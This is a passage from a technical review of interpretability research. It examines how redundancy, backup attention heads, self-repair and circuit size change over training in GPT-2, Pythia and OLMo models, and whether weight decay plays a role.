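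This differs from ungrokking because the training data never changed. Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency does not predict it, since the theory relies on weight decay to favour one circuit over another.

Prakash and Martin traced the collapse to unusual values in the weight matrices. They randomly shuffled the entries of each matrix, which should leave only noise, and checked whether any direction still had a far larger gain than noise would produce. They call such directions correlation traps, and the number of traps rose as test accuracy fell. Some of the traps in the digit network corresponded to individual training examples, so the network appears to have started memorising again after learning to generalise.

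Weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the fall in accuracy in the digit network. An earlier version of the study, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), also reports dips in test performance with decay, but describes the late collapse only for training without it. These results support the idea that decay limits some forms of late memorisation. Decay does not make long training safe, however, since four of Verma's 20 long runs lost their accuracy even with it.

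Ten million steps is about 70 times the length of a Pythia run, and the network trained repeatedly on the same small dataset, so language models may never reach this stage. The result still suggests that more training does not always simplify a network that has finished grokking, because new memorisation can form if weight decay is too weak.

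## What studies of training checkpoints show

Weight decay alone is probably too slow to finish a cleanup in most language models, but redundant components could still disappear during training for other reasons. Researchers can check for this by running the same test on a series of checkpoints. The results so far are mixed. Attention became more redundant by one measure in a GPT-2 run, and the number of heads that do a similar job more than tripled late in an OLMo-2 run. In Pythia models, however, a grammatical skill came to depend on far fewer neurons. These results concern different kinds of redundancy, and none comes from comparing different strengths of weight decay.

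### Attention output that becomes easier to predict

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Learning to Forget Attention*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch. At four checkpoints, they tested how well a linear formula could predict each attention layer's output from the residual stream just before that layer. Their score is

predictability = 1 − (size of the prediction error) / (size of the attention output)

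so a score of 1 means that the formula predicts the output perfectly.

| Training step | Predictability | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 4.21 |
| 50,000 | 0.67 | 3.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.71 | 3.31 |
| 300,000 | 0.72 | 3.18 |

Three quarters of the rise came before step 50,000, when the loss was also falling fastest. Shihab and colleagues call this quantity "redundancy" and conclude that ordinary training does nothing to reduce it.

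However, the score measures how predictable a head's output is from the stream, not whether another head duplicates it. Two heads that write unrelated things can both score high. Two identical heads that fetch a name from earlier in the sentence would both score low if the stream at the current position did not yet contain that name. The score could therefore rise while the number of duplicate heads fell.

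A high score doesn't mean a layer can be removed either. If a layer doubles a signal already in the stream, a linear formula can predict its output perfectly, but later layers may depend on the stronger signal. Heads 1 and 3 in the modular addition network have a similar effect on the embedding.

The same caution applies to the best-known figure from Shihab and colleagues, who say that 88% of attention operations in the released GPT-2 models retrieve predictable information. That figure matches the average of two predictability scores, 0.84 for the 124-million-parameter model and 0.92 for the 355-million-parameter one. It describes the size of the prediction errors, not the share of operations that a model could skip. Their breakdown by head is more informative because it shows how uneven the scores are, with 34% of heads above 0.8 and 25% below 0.5.

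Shihab and colleagues propose a different architecture to reduce this kind of redundancy, with a small memory that learns to predict what attention would retrieve and a router that skips attention when the prediction is good enough. The training loss penalises attention and rewards use of the memory. On a synthetic task they designed for the purpose, attention use fell by a factor of 37.8 during training. Weight decay has no comparable effect, because it penalises the size of the attention weights and not how often the model uses attention.

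### A skill that moves onto fewer neurons

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest fall. They studied how Pythia models choose between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The guard near the doctors", where the verb must agree with "guard", not "doctors". They used one run of Pythia-1B and ten of Pythia-410M with different random seeds.

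The models learned this skill very early. Pythia-1B got 99.0% of the sentence pairs right by step 2,000 of 143,000, compared with 94.8% at the end of training. Improvement at the task therefore can't explain the later changes in its circuit.

To count the neurons involved, Yao and colleagues measured the gap G, the average log of how many times more probable the model makes the correct verb than the wrong one. They then changed a group of neurons in two ways:

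necessity = (G − G with the neurons set to their average values) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the neurons' values from the opposite sentence) / (G − G on the opposite sentence)

The opposite sentence changes the subject from singular to plural, or from plural to singular. If the group carries all the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, both measures are close to 100%. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject's position by estimated importance and looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that reached 50% on both measures. The table shows the size of this group, with the median and range calculated from their results for the ten Pythia-410M runs.

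| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, median | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M, range | 345–766 | 68–357 | 29–349 | 14–178 | 9–58 | 6–255 |

The counts are estimates, because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, but the early drop is far too large to be measurement error. The later, smaller groups were also mostly subsets of the earlier ones. For example, all 21 neurons in Pythia-1B's group at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000.

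The trend largely stopped after step 18,000, with seven eighths of training still to come. From then on, the count fell in five of the Pythia-410M runs, rose in four and stayed the same in one. In Pythia-1B it rose from 21 to 31. A steady pressure against redundancy should have kept lowering the count.

Weight decay alone is also too slow to explain the early drop. Pythia-1B's count fell from 555 to 42 between steps 2,000 and 8,000. Even at the smallest Pythia models' learning rate, which is higher than the larger models', 6,000 steps of decay would leave an unsupported weight at about 55% of its original size. The training loss must have caused most of the shift of the skill onto fewer neurons. Yao and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that the model first uses whatever features help and then builds a more specialised circuit on top of them.

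#### What the count leaves out

The count can fall even if the other neurons still contribute. Suppose 500 neurons each supply 0.2% of the gap, so 250 are needed to reach half. If 20 of them later supply 4% each, 13 are enough, although the other 480 still supply a fifth of the total. The result also depends on the threshold. When Yao and colleagues required 70% instead of 50%, Pythia-1B's count rose again at the final checkpoint.

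The count does not distinguish between kinds of redundancy either. The hundreds of neurons in the early circuit might have been near-copies, or each might have added something different. Backup neurons would also raise the count. They compensate when other neurons are ablated, so the necessity of the ablated group stays low until the group includes them.

Yao and colleagues compare the change to grokking, but the resemblance is only partial, because the later circuit did not replace a lookup table that failed on new inputs. The early circuit already handled the test sentences well, though the model had probably seen few of them in training because the team generated them from templates.

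A compact circuit can become diffuse again late in training. Two of the ten Pythia-410M runs had sudden jumps in training loss, and in both the neuron count rose again at about the same time. One of these runs ended with 255 neurons in its group, only one of which was among the 35 at step 50,000. That run had lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and then relearned it.

#### Counting whole components instead

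A coarser measure shows no such decline. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using four tasks that included verb agreement and GPT-2's name-completion task. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance and counted its attention heads and MLP blocks.

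Circuit size sometimes held steady and sometimes fluctuated a lot, with no clear pattern by model or task. But larger models had larger circuits on all four tasks, and the correlations between model size and average circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9.

The two studies can both be right because one counts heads and MLP blocks and the other counts neurons. Pythia-1B has 144 heads and MLP blocks in total, but 131,072 MLP neurons. An MLP block counts as one component whether the task uses 500 of its neurons or five, so a skill can become concentrated in a few neurons without changing the number of components in its circuit.

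### Heads that change jobs

The same checkpoints show that the parts responsible for a skill can change while the skill itself stays stable. In Pythia-1B, attention heads carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Yao and colleagues scored each head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency:

| Head | Step 5,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
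|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 7 | 51% | 43% | 25% | 9% | 4% |
| Layer 15, head 2 | 24% | 18% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| Layer 13, head 7 | 12% | 22% | 41% | 55% | 67% |

A head in layer 13 gradually took over from one in layer 15, and most of the relevant neurons switched to the new route. The leading head also changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in six of the ten Pythia-410M runs.

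These scores show that one head's contribution fell, but not whether that head became useless or a backup. The old head is in a later layer than the new one, so it could respond if the new head's signal were missing. At the final checkpoint, Yao and colleagues replaced the new head's output with its average, and the gap fell from 3.48 to 1.15, so about a third of the behaviour survived. Some of that comes from the other head in layer 15, which was still active. To find out whether the old head also helps, a researcher would have to remove the new one and see whether the old one's importance grows.

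Tigges and colleagues saw similar handovers in Pythia-160M. One head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another, the model's main successor head, raised the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer became better at it.

Task performance and the overall method hardly changed during these handovers. In the name-completion task, one group of heads detects the repeated name, a second steers attention away from it, and a third copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. At checkpoints after the circuit had formed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected heads. The scores were generally above 50% and stayed fairly stable, even when individual heads changed roles.

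They thought self-repair might help keep performance stable, but left this to future work. If the replacement head was already a backup, it could have taken over immediately. If not, the training loss would have had to build it up as the old head weakened. Ablating the old head at checkpoints before the handover would distinguish these cases, since only an existing backup would compensate immediately.

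In several models that Tigges and colleagues studied, the total strength of successor behaviour in the circuit declined after its early peak, while performance on the related task did not. This may reflect a real fall in the number of copies. They suggest that fewer heads may have been producing the behaviour, each with a larger effect, but they did not test this by ablation.

### Surplus heads with the same function

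An experiment on a much smaller transformer shows why a network might acquire extra heads. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what came after it. Their network had two attention layers and no MLP blocks. It received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a random label, and had to output the label for one of the two characters.

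All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour. The strongest, head 3, emerged first. The trained network got 99.99% of its training examples right. Accuracy was still about 98% when head 3 was the only active head in the second layer, and also when head 3 was removed and the other seven were left in place. Removing any other single head had almost no effect.

The eight heads are close to active copies, since they all do the same kind of work at the same time and their contributions add up. Ablating a single head could mislead, because seven of the eight would appear unimportant. The network had no dropout, so something else in training must have produced the surplus heads.

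Singh and colleagues then trained the network with only one second-layer head active from the start, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Every version eventually learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but were not needed for the final result.

This is another exception to the premise that nothing else rewards redundant parts. The reward can come early in training and then disappear, leaving parts the finished network does not need. Weight decay might remove them later, particularly because an exact copy of an attention head usually increases the penalty. However, the experiment was about how induction heads form and does not show whether weight decay removes these parts.

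In a full-sized language model, heads with the same function can also multiply late in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) follows retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from earlier in a text, through 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2. The model had about 100 of these heads for the first 2 trillion tokens. The number then rose sharply and settled between 300 and 449 through the last checkpoint, at 3.9 trillion tokens.

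The count alone can't show how many of these heads are spare, because heads that share a general behaviour can still specialise in different kinds of text. The count also comes from a single training run, and the paper warns that the abrupt rise may depend on that run's optimiser, data or learning-rate schedule.

### Self-repair during fine-tuning

The closest measurement of self-repair over time comes from fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a trained model to a particular task. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences from the name-completion task for up to 100 epochs. They used Rushing and Nanda's formula to measure self-repair after ablating head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the three Name Mover Heads, and found that it grew roughly in proportion to training time until a more abrupt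 change.

Chhabra and colleagues suggest that the number of backups increased because of dropout and what they call circuit amplification, in which existing heads perform their functions more strongly and new heads start performing the same functions. They say that this explanation needs further investigation.

There is good evidence of amplification. For example, head 10.10 was a backup in the original model, but after three epochs it behaved like a Name Mover Head, and its direct contribution to the task had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. The table shows how the whole circuit changed. Its last column gives the difference between the new circuit and GPT-2's original one when both run with the fine-tuned weights.

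| Epochs | Gap between the two names' logits | Circuit's share of the model | Contribution of the added parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 1.92% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 1.95% | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 1.98% | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 2.25% | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 2.68% | 0.41 |

The circuit kept growing, but the share of its logit gap supplied by the added parts fell from 19% after three epochs to about 1.5% after 100. On this narrow task, further training seems to have produced more parts that the model could do without. The comparison may understate their importance, though, because the original heads might partly compensate when the new ones are missing.

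The rise in self-repair is harder to interpret, because it may only reflect larger contributions overall. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair makes up for 0.3 of it. If fine-tuning triples every contribution, the direct effect becomes 1.5 and self-repair becomes 0.9. Self-repair still makes up for 60% of the loss, so the model is no better protected. In these models almost all contributions did grow, including those of the Negative Name Mover Heads, which produce self-repair without being backups. Reporting self-repair as a share of the direct effect would partly correct for this. Counting backups would still require ablating the main heads and testing the others one by one.

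This experiment also provides very little evidence about weight decay. Chhabra and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay strength of 0.1 and batches of 10 sentences. In PyTorch's convention, decay alone would shrink a weight by at most about 6% over all 100 epochs, and by about 0.2% over the first three. Fine-tuning repeats a small dataset many times, which should favour cleanup, but the decay here was much too weak to cause it.

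### What else changes between checkpoints

A trend across checkpoints shows what happened during training, not which pressure caused it. At least four other explanations compete with weight decay.

The most obvious confound in comparing checkpoints is that the model is still learning. GPT-2's validation loss fell from 4.21 to 3.18 while the predictability of its attention output rose. Better models may keep more useful information in the residual stream, which would make attention easier to predict. Learning can also turn a backup component into a main one on other kinds of text, so a researcher who tests only one task may mistake it for redundant. Yao and colleagues limited the first problem by choosing a skill that had stopped improving, but the rest of the model was still learning, and its neurons may have taken on other functions.

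The learning rate usually falls during training too. Lower rates make the weights less noisy and, in the AdamW convention, also weaken decay. At the end of a Pythia run, decay shrinks the weights only a tenth as much per step as it did at the peak learning rate. Late checkpoints therefore differ from early ones in noise and effective decay as well as in training time. This also makes it harder to interpret the clones that formed late in image classifiers. The falling learning rate does not explain the drop in Yao and colleagues' neuron counts, since Pythia's rate fell by only about 3% between steps 2,000 and 18,000.

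Changing circuits also make it difficult to compare the number of backups across checkpoints. To find backups, a researcher first removes the main heads, but these may differ between step 5,000 and step 143,000. In Pythia-1B, the layer 15 head was losing its role, so removing it at every checkpoint would leave less and less for other heads to repair. The number of backups would appear to fall even if the model had just as many for the new main head.

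The Pythia models all use a weight decay of 0.1, and the fine-tuning study also used a single strength. The effect of decay therefore can't be separated from the effect of training for longer. Comparing different model families would not solve this, because they also differ in data, architecture and learning rate.

The random seed adds to the uncertainty. Yao and colleagues' final neuron counts for Pythia-410M ranged from 6 to 58 across runs that differed only in seed, even without the two runs that had loss jumps. With that much variation, comparing two decay strengths using one run each would show almost nothing about the effect of decay.

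### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have followed backups through pretraining, either at one decay strength or at several. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) studies "repair" in Pythia-1.4B, but it uses the word for researchers correcting the model's wrong answers by changing its internal values, not for the model compensating for a missing part. The share of failures repaired this way rises from 2% at an early checkpoint to 67% at a late one.

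The methods needed for a proper test already exist, but in separate studies. Kobayashi and colleagues and Han and colleagues trained otherwise similar language models at several weight decay strengths, but measured rank rather than backups. Gong and colleagues have a method for finding backups, but tested only finished models.

In a decisive experiment, researchers would train the same model on the same data at several weight decay strengths, including zero, with several random seeds at each. They would leave out dropout, which might also create backups. At each checkpoint, they would again identify the main heads for several tasks, remove them, and measure how much the importance of every other head grows. They would hold layer normalisation's divisor fixed so that rescaling did not count as repair.

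Researchers would also need to test whether the backups were spare by ablating them in the intact model and measuring the loss on ordinary text.

The measurements would take little compute. Gong and colleagues' method takes 37 seconds on one GPU to score all 384 heads of Pythia-410M for one set of main heads. Five decay strengths, four seeds and 20 checkpoints per run would require 400 measurements, or about four hours per task. The compute needed rises faster than model size, because larger models have more heads and each ablation takes longer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) estimates that ablating every head takes computation proportional to the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times as large would need about 21 times as much.

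Training the 20 models would cost far more. A cheaper option would be to continue training several copies of a single public checkpoint, with different decay strengths and a constant learning rate. All copies would begin with the same backups, so any later difference beyond the variation between seeds would come from the decay. This design could show whether decay removes existing backups, but not whether it prevents them from forming. Small models would be best to test first, because their higher learning rates give decay more time to act.

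Stronger decay also changes how well a model learns, so the researchers should compare models with similar losses as well as models at the same step. They could add D'Angelo and colleagues' control, a model trained without decay but with a matched effective learning rate, to help show whether any difference in backups came from shrinking the weights or from the learning rate.
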